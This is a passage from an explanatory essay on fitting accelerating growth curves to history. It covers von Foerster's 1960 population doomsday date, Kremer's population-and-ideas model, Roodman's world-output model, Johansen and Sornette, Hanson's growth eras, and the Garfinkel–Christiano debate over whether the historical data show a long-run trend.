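The continuous equation is a good approximation while each round adds only a small percentage to A. It predicts a tenfold rise about two months too early. It predicts a millionfold rise about six months too early if the gain per round has no limit, and about 18 months too early if a round can at most double A.

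At the starting pace of 10% a month, A would grow by a factor of about 31 in three years. In both versions with monthly rounds, A grows by more than that between months 2 and 13, so three years of progress at the starting pace take only eleven months. In this case, people who use the power law are right that the missing singularity makes little difference.

Ten years at the starting pace would multiply A by about 93,000. With no limit on the gain per round, A can grow this much in one year. But if a round takes a month and can at most double A, twelve rounds multiply it by no more than 4,096, so ten years of progress cannot happen in one year, whatever the growth exponent.

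## What happened when world population was used to set the date?

The best-known date for a singularity, Friday 13 November 2026, has already passed. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and calculated that if the population kept growing the same way, it would become infinite on that day.

Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. His equation has an advantage over the models of combining inventions because it describes world population, which people had counted, or at least estimated, at known dates.

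### From cooperation to a hyperbola

The paper begins with an imaginary population in paradise, where food is unlimited and nothing is dangerous. The population's growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate, so if both are constant, the population grows exponentially.

As real animals grow in number, they compete for food and attract predators, so the growth rate falls and the population follows a logistic curve. Biologists had found that this curve described fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

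Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that humans might be an exception because they communicate and so can form coalitions. In the extreme case, the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. Extra people make this player stronger, so the growth rate might rise with the population instead of falling. They assumed that the growth rate is proportional to some power of the population and used historical data to find the power, without modeling how cooperation has this effect.

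The data were 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ almost to 1960. Von Foerster and colleagues discarded any estimates that seemed to be copies of others. They then used least squares, a standard method for finding the curve that lies closest to a set of points, and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The estimates typically differ from the curve by about 7%. In the power law dA/dt = kA^r, the growth exponent r is 2.01, so the relative growth rate rises almost exactly in proportion to the population.

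### Where the years come from

Each of the 24 estimates pairs a number of people with a year, and these pairs calibrate the model. Between the first estimate and the last, the population on the curve rises from about 95 million to 2.7 billion. If historians had found that this rise took 20,000 years instead of 2,000, with every interval ten times as long, the exponent would be the same, but the curve would reach infinity about 670 years after 1960 instead of 67.

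*Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* explains that the fitted date of 2026.87 falls on 13 November, which was also von Foerster's birthday, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). The choice of a day was a joke, because the paper gives the date a margin of 5.5 years either way. The New York Times was more careful in 1960, when its report said "or thereabouts", as quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026).

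Even a margin of 5.5 years may be too narrow. *End of the world in 2026?*, which includes an interactive version of the curve, notes that a singularity in about 2100 also fits reasonably well if the power in the formula is 1.17 instead of 0.99. But that alternative matches the 1960 population growth rate less well, implying about 0.8% a year when the true figure was near 2%.

Von Foerster and colleagues defended their date by calculating that, with the same equation, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought the error in 1960 would be about 10 years. Each error is between about 14% and 25% of the time then remaining until the predicted date.

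The comparison is less impressive than it looks because Charlemagne had no estimates of world population, so the calculation uses modern ones. It also measures his error against the date from the 1960 fit, so it tests only whether the trend was steady up to 1960.

They also argued that a forecast for 2027 extrapolated only 4% beyond their last observation. That percentage depends on counting years from the birth of Christ, which has no special place in the equation. If we count population doublings instead, their data covered about five, and the curve predicts infinitely many between 1960 and 2027.

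### The growth rate gave an earlier date

The paper has a simple formula for the growth rate, which is the earlier formula for the time remaining in another form:

growth rate = 0.99 / years left

In 1960 the predicted singularity was 67 years away, so the population should have been growing by about 1.5% a year. The observed rate was near 2%. At that rate, the same model and exponent give 49.5 years, which puts the singularity around 2010. The growth rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to an ABC News report that IBTimes UK summarises, and that figure gives 2006.

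The two methods give different dates because they use different evidence. The fitted curve gives 1960 hardly more weight than the Middle Ages, while the growth rate reflects only the years just before the forecast, when death rates were falling unusually quickly. If population had followed the hyperbola exactly, both methods would have given the same date. The gap of 17 to 21 years was an early sign that population had departed from the curve, though at that point it was growing faster than the curve implied.

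### Was it a serious forecast?

MacEachern (2026) recounts in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that the article was a sensation. Newspapers around the world discussed it, and it inspired a series of *Pogo* comic strips. The paper's best-known line is that people's descendants will have enough to eat but be "squeezed to death". Von Foerster's archive shows that an earlier draft had them choking.

Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite. The paper's subtitle also makes the date conditional, with the words "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". But MacEachern notes that von Foerster, who had once trained as a magician, always kept up the pretence in public. When Science sent him a letter about the paper, he mistook it for an attack and wrote a withering reply, which he had to revise at the last minute when he learned that the letter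 was a joke.

The paper seriously recommended a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. Because medicine was lengthening lives and nobody wanted to reverse that, the control would have to work through births. Von Foerster and colleagues estimated that this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family.

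Some readers took the forecast seriously. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), which republishes another retrospective by MacEachern, reports that from the 1960s to the 1980s, textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography cited the equation, usually without irony. A witness from the chemical industry also cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963.

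### The early criticism

Mathematicians and demographers wrote to Science to call the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". Von Foerster and colleagues defended both the mathematics and the conclusion.

In 1962 von Foerster and colleagues published another letter, *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. Demographers use "projection" for a calculation of what follows from certain assumptions, and "forecast" for a claim about what will happen. By this definition the 1960 paper contains a projection, because of its "if". But a projection is useful for planning only if there are reasons to think its assumptions will hold.

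According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), critics argued that the model ignored practical limits on how quickly a human population can grow, an objection that needed no new data. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America known for its large families, grew by about 4% a year between 1880 and 1950, which is close to the highest rate demographers have recorded. On von Foerster's curve, world population growth reaches that rate in early 2002, when the population is about 7.5 billion. If growth had then stayed at 4%, the population would have been about 20 billion on the supposed doomsday.

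A minimum generation time limits population growth, as it does AI development. Pregnancy takes nine months, and children take years to grow up. By the middle of 2025, however, the population on the curve doubles in less than nine months.

The objection was correct, and it would have been a good reason to ignore the predicted infinity. But it could not show that the equation was wrong about the next 40 years, and the equation did surprisingly well over that period.

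### Sixty years of results

The paper left 1958 out of its calculations, so that year can serve as a first, very small out-of-sample test. The curve gives 2.7 billion people for 1958, and the United Nations (UN) now estimates about 2.9 billion, an error of about the usual size.

The systems scientist Umpleby lists the main later tests in *Papers on World Population*, including a 1975 article in Science by the mathematician James Serrin, *Is Doomsday on Target?* Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) says that the equation stayed on track through 1973, but the world had about 3.9 billion people that year, against 3.5 billion on the curve, so population was slightly ahead of the doomsday schedule. Umpleby reached the same conclusion in his 1987 article *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*.

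The table compares the curve with UN estimates for the middle of each year. The last column shows the date that von Foerster's formula gives from the growth rate of the previous ten years. If population followed the hyperbola, this date would always be 2026 or 2027.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Actual growth over the previous ten years | Date of infinite population at that growth rate |
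|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.9% a year | 2007 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 2.0% a year | 2014 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9% a year | 2029 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 1.8% a year | 2040 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 1.5% a year | 2063 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 1.3% a year | 2082 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 1.2% a year | 2101 |

The curve puts world population above 25 billion by 2020, a figure that news reports often compare with the UN's figure of about 8.2 billion for 2024. That comparison understates the curve's error, because the curve's value for the middle of 2024 is 76 billion.

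Recent retrospectives date the failure differently. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, interviewed for Popular Science, points to the early 1960s, when the growth rate peaked. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) relays his view that the model matched reality only until the demographic picture changed. The economist Javier Birchenall told ABC News that the figures made sense until around the 1980s. MacEachern puts the divergence at about 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms has population still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to doomsday, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

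These dates are compatible, because each describes a different stage of the same departure:

- the growth rate stopped rising in the early 1960s
- by the 1980s it was clearly lower than the curve required
- the total number of people fell below the curve in about 1993, because the rapid growth after the war had given it a head start

Anyone who checked only the total population would not have noticed the failure until about thirty years after growth stopped accelerating. The last column of the table shows it much earlier. Between 1970 and 1990, the date of infinity moved 26 years later in only 20 years, and it has receded even faster since then.

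The good agreement up to the 1980s is therefore weaker evidence for the equation than it seems. Population first grew faster than the curve and then more slowly, and the two errors partly cancelled out. Still, as MacEachern emphasises, the equation's forecasts for the 1970s and 1980s were more accurate than those of many demographers. That is a respectable record for a formula with three fitted numbers and no information about births, medicine or contraception.

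### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues never explained in detail why more people should mean faster growth. The economist Michael Kremer did so in 1993, in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, by combining two older ideas.

The first comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued that population rises until it uses up the available food. With a fixed amount of land, Kremer writes total output as

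Y = A p^α

where A is the level of technology, p is the population and α is a number between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, extra people add less and less output, so output per person falls as the population grows. If people have more than they need to live on, the population rises until output per person is back at subsistence level. Better technology therefore produces more people, who are no richer than before. If α is ½, for example, doubling A allows four times as many people.

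The second idea is that everyone can use an invention once somebody has made it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people make twice as many inventions, and the whole population benefits from all of them. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to population:

growth rate of A = πp

where π measures how inventive each person is. Because population has to keep up with technology, its growth rate is 1/(1 − α) times that of technology, and so

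dp/dt = [π/(1 − α)] × p²

This is the power law with r = 2, almost exactly the exponent in von Foerster's curve. The fraction in brackets is the rate constant, and the theory does not give its value.

Kremer tested the equation with estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. He compared the growth rate in each period with the population at its start and found that the annual growth rate was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. Population accounted for about 92% of the variation in growth rates. Von Foerster's curve gives almost the same number, since 1.5% growth at 2.8 billion people is about 0.53 points per billion.

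The match is encouraging, but both results rely on much the same history, so they are not independent. The world had fewer than a billion people until about 1800, so the slope depends heavily on the last two centuries. Figures for earlier periods are often rough reconstructions.

Critics also doubt that inventors are spread so evenly. A few places, such as ancient Greece, Song dynasty China and Renaissance Italy, produced a large share of inventions, while far larger populations elsewhere invented very little. This is a strong objection to applying the model to one country or century, but it matters less for the whole world over thousands of years, provided that a larger population makes such places more likely and their inventions spread.

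### A test without dates

Kremer's other test doesn't depend on when anything happened. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas covered the land that had connected several parts of the world. This left five separate populations:

1. the Old World of Africa, Asia and Europe
2. the Americas
3. Australia
4. Tasmania
5. Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania

Kremer assumes that the regions all had roughly the same technology before they were separated, so the larger ones supported more people. If more people produce more ideas, the larger a region was, the further its technology should have progressed by the time Europeans began to reconnect the regions around 1500.

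The Old World was the most advanced and had about five people per square kilometre. The Americas came next, with cities and farming but only about 0.4 people per square kilometre. Australia's hunter-gatherers numbered about 0.03 per square kilometre, and the Tasmanians used simpler tools than the Australians. The population of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

Changing the time unit does not change this order, so even an uncalibrated model can pass or fail the test.

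If the five regions had finished in random order, the chance of getting this exact order would have been 1 in 120. That overstates the evidence, because the regions differed in more than size. The Old World had most of the large animals that people could domesticate, and much of Australia is desert. Population estimates for Tasmania are also too uncertain to show that it was more thinly populated than Australia. But the result still supports the link from people to ideas without relying on world totals.

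### The demographic transition

The second link in Kremer's loop, from ideas back to people, stopped holding. Demographers call this change the demographic transition. Birth and death rates both start high. Death rates fall first, so the population grows quickly. Birth rates fall later, and growth slows again.

Suppose a hypothetical population has 40 births and 35 deaths a year for every 1,000 people, so it grows by 0.5% a year. If medicine and better food cut deaths to 15, growth rises to 2.5%. When births later fall to 20, growth returns to 0.5%. Someone who fitted a curve during the second stage would see a sharp acceleration.

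Origo's Hungarian news article *Két hét múlva világvége?* ("The end of the world in two weeks?", 2026) attributes the failure of von Foerster's forecast mainly to people having smaller families. Population growth had accelerated because medicine, hygiene and food production kept more children alive, not because people were having more children. Once parents could expect their children to survive, they had fewer, and contraception and the move to cities reduced family size further.

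Kremer allowed for this in a fuller version of his model, in which higher incomes raise population growth in poor societies but lower it in rich ones. Once technology improves faster than the population can grow, people become richer and eventually choose to have smaller families. More ideas then lead to higher incomes instead of more people, and hyperbolic growth ends without a shortage of food or space.

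The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster and colleagues recommended this cut, although most of it happened without a central control mechanism. In 1960, it would have stopped population growth, because about twice as many people were being born as were dying. The death rate has also roughly halved since then, so the population is still growing. According to Origo, the latest UN projections show the population peaking at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then declining.

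By 1960, birth rates had already fallen in many rich countries, so the general pattern was known, but the timing of the turn was much harder to predict. The demographer Peter McDonald told ABC News that fertility is difficult to predict more than about ten years ahead, far less than the 67 years that von Foerster's curve needed.

### Was the singularity cancelled?

The blogger Scott Alexander drew a broader conclusion in an essay that SSC Podcast (2019) released as audio. He argued that if technology depends on the number of people, the end of hyperbolic population growth should also have ended the path towards a technological singularity, which he described as "cancelled". The doubling time of world output, like that of population, had been shrinking until around 1960 and then stopped.

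Alexander labelled parts of the essay "very speculative", and the argument has a gap. Research depends on how many people do it, and that number can rise quickly even when the population does not. Alexander acknowledged that a growing share of people had become researchers, but he thought the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas would counteract this. The net effect is uncertain, so slower population growth alone does not show that technology must slow by the same amount.

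He also described how the loop could restart. If AI systems can do research, a richer economy can buy more of them, and their discoveries make the economy richer still. Extra wealth then adds researchers without the wait for children to be born and grow up.

Even if he is right, that does not make von Foerster's date a valid forecast. Von Foerster's rate constant describes how quickly people turned discoveries into more people, so it does not apply to a feedback loop that runs through AI.

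## Does the history of world output give a better date?

World population fell below its hyperbolic curve once people had smaller families, but the world economy slowed much less because output per person kept rising. Output may also be a better guide than population to how much a society can invent. David Roodman, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), therefore fitted an accelerating curve to gross world product, the value of everything people produce in a year. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he reports that output on the fitted curve becomes infinite in about 2047.

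### Twelve thousand years of output

For the distant past, gross world product is population multiplied by a guess at output per person. Roodman starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people and $400 each, which the economic historian Angus Maddison took as a subsistence income. That makes $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars. By 2019 the total was $73.6 trillion.

The table divides his series into periods.

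| Period | Output at the start (billions of 1990 dollars) | Average growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 1.6 | 0.04% a year | 1,800 years |
| AD 1 to 1500 | 78 | 0.08% a year | 830 years |
| 1500 to 1820 | 274 | 0.3% a year | 220 years |
| 1820 to 1913 | 741 | 1.4% a year | 49 years |
| 1913 to 1950 | 2,767 | 1.8% a year | 39 years |
| 1950 to 1973 | 5,318 | 4.8% a year | 14 years |
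| 1973 to 2019 | 16,009 | 3.3% a year | 21 years |

Growth speeds up in every period except the last.

The early figures are weak. Most of the ancient population numbers come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they had "not often" pulled their numbers out of the sky. Other historians' totals rarely differ from one another by more than 30%, but in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) warns that they agree partly because of copying.

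Maddison's figures for output per person go back only to AD 1, with nothing between then and 1000. Roodman fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming output per person rose and fell with population. That assumption is probably backwards for the Black Death. His series shows output per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, whereas historians think average incomes in Europe rose after the plague.

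### An equation with random shocks

A plague or an early invention changes the level from which all later growth starts. A smooth curve like von Foerster's leaves this out, because population returns to the same path after every disturbance. Roodman's equation lets the shocks accumulate:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σY^(1+B/2)dW

- Y is gross world product, in billions of dollars.
- sY^(1+B) is the power law from the earlier sections. The number s does the job of the rate constant k, and 1 + B is the growth exponent r, so growth is hyperbolic if B is above 0.
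- δY is a steady gain or loss. In the fit δ is slightly negative, as it would be if people gradually forgot some of what they knew.
- dW is a random push, up or down, that is independent of all earlier ones, and σ sets the size of the pushes.

Roodman argues that ordinary economic theory should lead us to expect B to be above 0. He imagines an economy that produces one unit of output a year from one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills is like adding a second identical economy, so it doubles output. Doubling technology doubles output again, to four units a year.

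The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input gains four units instead of one, rising from two to six. Tripling the first three inputs triples output, and tripling technology triples it again, so output rises from 4 to 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

Textbook models don't produce this acceleration because they are built on the assumption that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the world becomes. Roodman finds that assumption hard to defend over thousands of years, because richer societies spend more on research.

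### How Roodman gets to 2047

For any choice of s, B, δ and σ, the equation gives the probability of each recorded level of output, given the previous level. Roodman searches for the values of these four parameters that make the whole record most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. His preferred version uses 35 observations, and the oldest count about a third as much as the newest.

The best estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so r is about 1.55. The best estimate of s is 0.000147 per year. With these values, the equation gives growth of 7.1% a year at 2019's level of output. The earlier formula for the time remaining, 1/((r−1)g), then gives about 25 years. The shocks delay the median date slightly, to 2047, because fluctuations slow compound growth. For example, an economy that shrinks by 10% and then grows by 10% ends up 1% smaller.

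Roodman also ran the equation forward from 10,000 BC thousands of times, each time with different shocks. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulated histories, which is a good fit. But the timing of the explosion varied by thousands of years. In one set of twenty runs, output became infinite before 3000 BC in one run and was still finite in AD 5000 in others.

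He had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible but not certain. But starting from 2019, the equation gives a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never becomes infinite. This is not a real-world probability, because it assumes that the equation is right and will stay right forever.

Roodman's median date for the explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. This range describes how precisely the data determine the median and leaves out future shocks. Even if the model's four parameters were exactly right, his formulas imply that 95% of simulated futures would explode between about 2038 and 2062.

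### Predicting later periods from earlier ones

To test the model out of sample, Roodman fitted it to the data up to a given date, predicted the next observation, and repeated this for successively later dates. If the model were right, about half of the actual values would be above their median predictions, with no pattern in which ones were.

When Roodman's model was fitted to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, although by then the fit included the start of the industrial revolution. The last four values, from 1990 onwards, were all at low percentiles. Roodman concludes that growth in the 19th century broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record implies.

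The equation's recent errors matter most for the date. World output grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, roughly half the 7.1% the equation gives for 2019. In Roodman's series, growth has reached 7.1% only once since 1950, in 1964.

The equation goes wrong here because it calculates growth from the level of output alone, so even after decades of slower growth it implies an immediate return to the old trend. If we keep r at 1.55 but use the actual growth rate of 3.7%, about 50 years remain from 2019, which puts the singularity around 2069. This is about 22 years later than Roodman's date, whereas the same change made von Foerster's date earlier.

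Roodman's date has also been moving later. His method gives 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019. The date will keep moving later as long as growth stays at 3.7%, because even with the four fitted numbers held fixed, each year of such growth shortens the time remaining by only about seven months.

Roodman's paper appeared on a preprint server in May 2026, but its text is from 2020 and its data end in 2019, so its date of 2047 is not a new estimate.

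### How the choice of data moves the date

Roodman repeated the fit with more data. He added three earlier observations, for 1 million, 300,000 and 25,000 BC, and used every year after 1950 instead of one year per decade.

| First observation | Data after 1950 | Number of observations | r | Growth the equation gives for 2019 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BC | One per decade | 38 | 1.63 | 8.5% | 2041 |
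| 10,000 BC | One per decade | 35 | 1.55 | 7.1% | 2047 |
| 1 million BC | Every year | 100 | 1.52 | 5.0% | 2060 |
| 10,000 BC | Every year | 97 | 1.43 | 4.4% | 2073 |

The first two rows show the effect of the three oldest observations, which rest on population guesses that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960. In these figures, output rises from $0.05 billion to $1.6 billion over 990,000 years, or about 0.00035% a year. Such slow growth in such a small economy makes the later acceleration look steeper, so including these observations raises r.

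When Roodman drops the three observations, which are guesses about the Stone Age, r falls from 1.63 to 1.55 and the equation's growth rate for 2019 falls from 8.5% to 7.1%. Without shocks, the time remaining before the singularity rises from 1/(0.63 × 0.085), or about 19 years, to 1/(0.55 × 0.071), or about 25, so the predicted date moves about six years later. Shocks add two or three years in both cases.

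Using annual data gives the decades since 1950 more influence and moves the date from 2047 to 2073. Roodman prefers one observation per decade because annual figures contain booms and recessions that soon reverse, which could bias the estimate of long-run acceleration downwards. This worry is reasonable, but he also notes that if the equation were correct, the spacing of the observations would need no adjustment. The 26-year difference is therefore a sign that the equation is incorrect.

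He also tested how errors in the old data would affect the date. Lowering every figure in proportion to its uncertainty, which cuts the earliest by almost two thirds, moves the date only to 2050. Raising them all in the same way moves it to 2043. These results are reassuring if historians have consistently guessed too high or too low, but they don't show how much a single bad figure in the middle of the series would move the date.

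Replacing his output series with an older one by the economist Brad DeLong changes the date more. With data to 2000, it moves from 2031 to 2022, which has already passed.

The date depends even more on which quantity is modeled. The same method gives 2175 for population and 2028 for output per person. The fit for output per person is poor, however, because the median simulated history explodes before 6600 BC.

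### What Roodman thinks the date means

Roodman does not take the infinity literally either, because new ideas take time to spread, but he thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the result. If the long-run pattern continues, he expects another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI.

He also takes the result as a warning that the world economy may be unstable in both directions. In one simulation, he adds natural resources that production uses up and that recover slowly. Output takes off as before, but then exhausts the resources and collapses. A model can therefore reproduce past acceleration without predicting endless growth.

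This claim is much weaker than a forecast for 2047, but better supported. It requires only that growth has tended to rise with the size of the economy, and it would still hold if the date moved by several decades.

### An accelerating curve with waves

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, had earlier arrived at 2052, give or take ten years. They were geophysicists who had studied how materials crack and how stock markets crash. In both cases, they found acceleration towards a critical date with oscillations on top, and they looked for the same pattern in human history. Their equation for population is

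p(t) = A + (t* − t)^z × [b + c × cos(ω ln(t* − t) + φ)]

Without the cosine, this is essentially von Foerster's hyperbola. The cosine adds waves that get shorter as t* approaches. In the best fit ω is 6.3, so each wave is about 2.7 times shorter than the last. If one peak came 270 years before the singularity, the next two would come 100 and 37 years before it.

Johansen and Sornette fitted the equation to world population from AD 0 to 1998. Without waves, the singular date was 2078. With waves, the best fit gave 2056 and a second solution gave 2079. The waves cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size, but they also added three free numbers to a short series, which nearly always improves a fit. Johansen and Sornette accept that the improvement does not prove the equation right.

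The range of ten years comes from repeating the fit with a few observations missing from the beginning or the end. Seven of the eight versions of the data gave similar dates. The range leaves out the eighth, which ended in 1970. This omission is serious because a fit to data that end early is the closest thing to a real forecast.

Although they say that population and world output share the same critical date, they never estimated a date from world output. They plotted DeLong's output figures with the singularity fixed at 2040, 2050 and 2060, and found that all three looked satisfactory. These plots are evidence of acceleration, but they can hardly single out 2052.

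A second date, 2053, comes from fitting a more elaborate version to the Dow Jones index of American share prices since 1790. The index stood at about 11,000 in 2000, and the fitted curve forecast 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, so the first forecast was only a few years early. But steady growth of 6% a year, with no singularity, would have taken the index to 35,000 by 2020. Only the 2026 forecast required accelerating growth, and the index began that year below 50,000.

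Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since about 1970. They argued that real systems never reach a mathematical singularity, because friction and limited size smooth it out, and that the slowdown showed the world had already entered the transition. The slowdown began 80 years before the predicted date, which they describe as only 4% of the period studied, but the percentage is small because that period is 2,000 years long. Their argument also makes the theory difficult to refute, since both faster and slower growth can count in its favour.

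### Hanson's eras of growth

Hanson, whose model of a machine economy came up in the background section, proposed in 2000 that the acceleration came from a few separate jumps. As Roodman describes it, his model covers 2 million years of world output and adds together several exponentials:

Y(t) = a₁e^(g₁t) + a₂e^(g₂t) + a₃e^(g₃t)

The three terms stand for hunting, farming and industry. All were present from the start, but the faster ones were at first too small to notice. The economy's growth rate is the average of g₁, g₂ and g₃, weighted by each term's share of output. It stays close to g₁ for a very long time, rises to g₂ when farming takes over and rises again to g₃ with industry. Growth is steady between these transitions, and output is finite at every date.

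According to Johansen and Sornette, Hanson found that each era grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. World output doubled in the 19 years to 2019. If the next era grew a hundred times faster, output would double in about 70 days.

Hanson thought such an era might begin within the next century, but the model contains very little information about when. A fourth era would need its own starting size, a₄, and a forecaster can't estimate it from the record while the new sector is still tiny. If a new sector doubled every 70 days, it would grow from a millionth of world output to 1% in less than three years, then match the rest of the economy 15 months later. Hanson's existing eras are calibrated in years, but a forecaster would still not know where the world is on the next era's growth curve.

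*Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?*, by the research group AI Impacts, explains that growth should therefore be slower during the present era than on a continuously accelerating curve. But the world may at some point enter a new era with much faster growth.

A series of exponential eras can resemble a hyperbola. Hanson also plotted output against the number of years left until 2050, with both on logarithmic scales, and found a fairly straight line with waves at the transitions between eras. A hyperbola would give a straight line on this plot. Roodman points out that exponential eras alone could produce a singularity if they followed one another without end, each faster and a hundred times shorter than the last, because infinitely many would fit into a finite time.

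### Was there a long-run trend at all?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the 20th century, and found very little support for it. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend.

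Garfinkel's main objection was to the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel also looked at archaeological evidence, including studies that estimate ancient populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. These studies gave at least weak evidence against steady acceleration, though he thought there was about a one in three chance that they were useless for this question.

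The early acceleration in growth depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. Roodman's series puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 168 million in AD 1 and 438 million in 1500, so average growth rose from 0.037% a year in the first period to 0.064% in the second. If the population in AD 1 was actually 250 million, growth was about 0.04% a year in both periods, with no acceleration. In his reply to Garfinkel, Paul Christiano agreed that an error of this size was easily possible and that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were mostly unreliable.

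Christiano still favoured continuous acceleration, for three reasons:

- A curve with random shocks needs fewer free numbers than three separate exponentials, so a good fit is more impressive.
- The data improve after 1500, and since then growth has risen in a way that three exponentials fit very badly.
- The belief in sudden revolutions comes from the same kind of historical guesswork that Garfinkel rejects elsewhere.

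Garfinkel replied that a shift from farming to industry would take a few centuries and look like acceleration while it lasted, so the data since 1500 fit both views. The period also began with an unusual event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which probably raised populations elsewhere. He found it hard to believe that one equation could describe foraging, farming and industrial economies. Foragers on the move could not build up capital such as draught animals, and farming societies had no organised research and little energy beyond what plants and animals supplied.

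Christiano objected that a long list of differences makes a sudden jump less likely, unless there is a reason for them all to change together. Garfinkel offered one such reason from the economic historian Robert Allen, who argued that growing trade raised English wages, that high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and that the machines made further research profitable. Neither convinced the other, and Garfinkel ended by calling the two views comparably plausible.

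A reply in the comments on Garfinkel's post, evidently from Roodman, pointed out that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in strict proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1). A singularity needs only B above 0, so rejecting B = 1 does not rule one out. Roodman's own estimate of B is 0.55.

The mathematics is right, but the early data remain inconclusive. When Garfinkel fitted the population figures up to 1700, he got a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes slower-than-exponential growth, exponential growth and growth with a singularity. The evidence that B is above 0 therefore comes mainly from the last few centuries, when both sides agree that growth accelerated. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* similarly calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

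Even Christiano said that the dates and probabilities from Roodman's model could not be trusted, and that Roodman agreed. He argued that growth has sped up before, at intervals that roughly match the doubling time of the economy, so each new doubling carries a real chance that it will happen again. He described the chance of an explosion soon as "maybe, maybe not", and added that after decades of slower growth, stagnation had also become more likely.

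## Can growth models say when stagnation will come?

Christiano thought that decades of slower growth had made stagnation more likely, but he gave no date for it. If growth is hyperbolic and we know the exponent, we can calculate the time left until the singularity from the present growth rate. To date stagnation, we also need to know the level at which the curve flattens.

### The time to the midpoint

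In the logistic equation, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate while A is still small. Growth is fastest when A reaches half of K and slows from then on, so that point is a reasonable date for the start of stagnation.

To find it, compare the growth achieved so far, A, with the growth still to come, K − A. According to the equation, A grows at a rate of k(1 − A/K), while K − A shrinks at a rate of kA/K. Their ratio, A/(K − A), grows at the sum of these two rates, which is exactly k. This ratio reaches 1 at the midpoint, so

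time to the midpoint = ln((K − A)/A) / k

Suppose k is 10% a year. The midpoint is ln 9 / 0.1 = 22 years away if the ceiling is ten times the present level, and ln 999 / 0.1 = 69 years away if it is a thousand times.

If the ceiling is far away, the date of the midpoint depends on the logarithm of the ceiling's height, so a tenfold error in the height shifts the date by only about 3.3 doublings. That is 23 years at 10% annual growth, but 115 years at 2%.

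### Why early growth does not reveal the ceiling

Both curves in the table pass through 1 today, and both have k = 10% a year.

| Date | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years ago | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| 20 years ago | 0.148 | 0.135 |
| Today | 1 | 1 |
| In 20 years | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| In 40 years | 8.6 | 52 |
| In 70 years | 9.9 | 523 |

Before today, the curves never differ by more than about 11%. A forecaster also has to estimate k, and a slightly different k for one curve would bring them even closer. It would be hard to tell them apart using historical data with errors of a few per cent, yet 70 years from now one is more than 50 times higher than the other.

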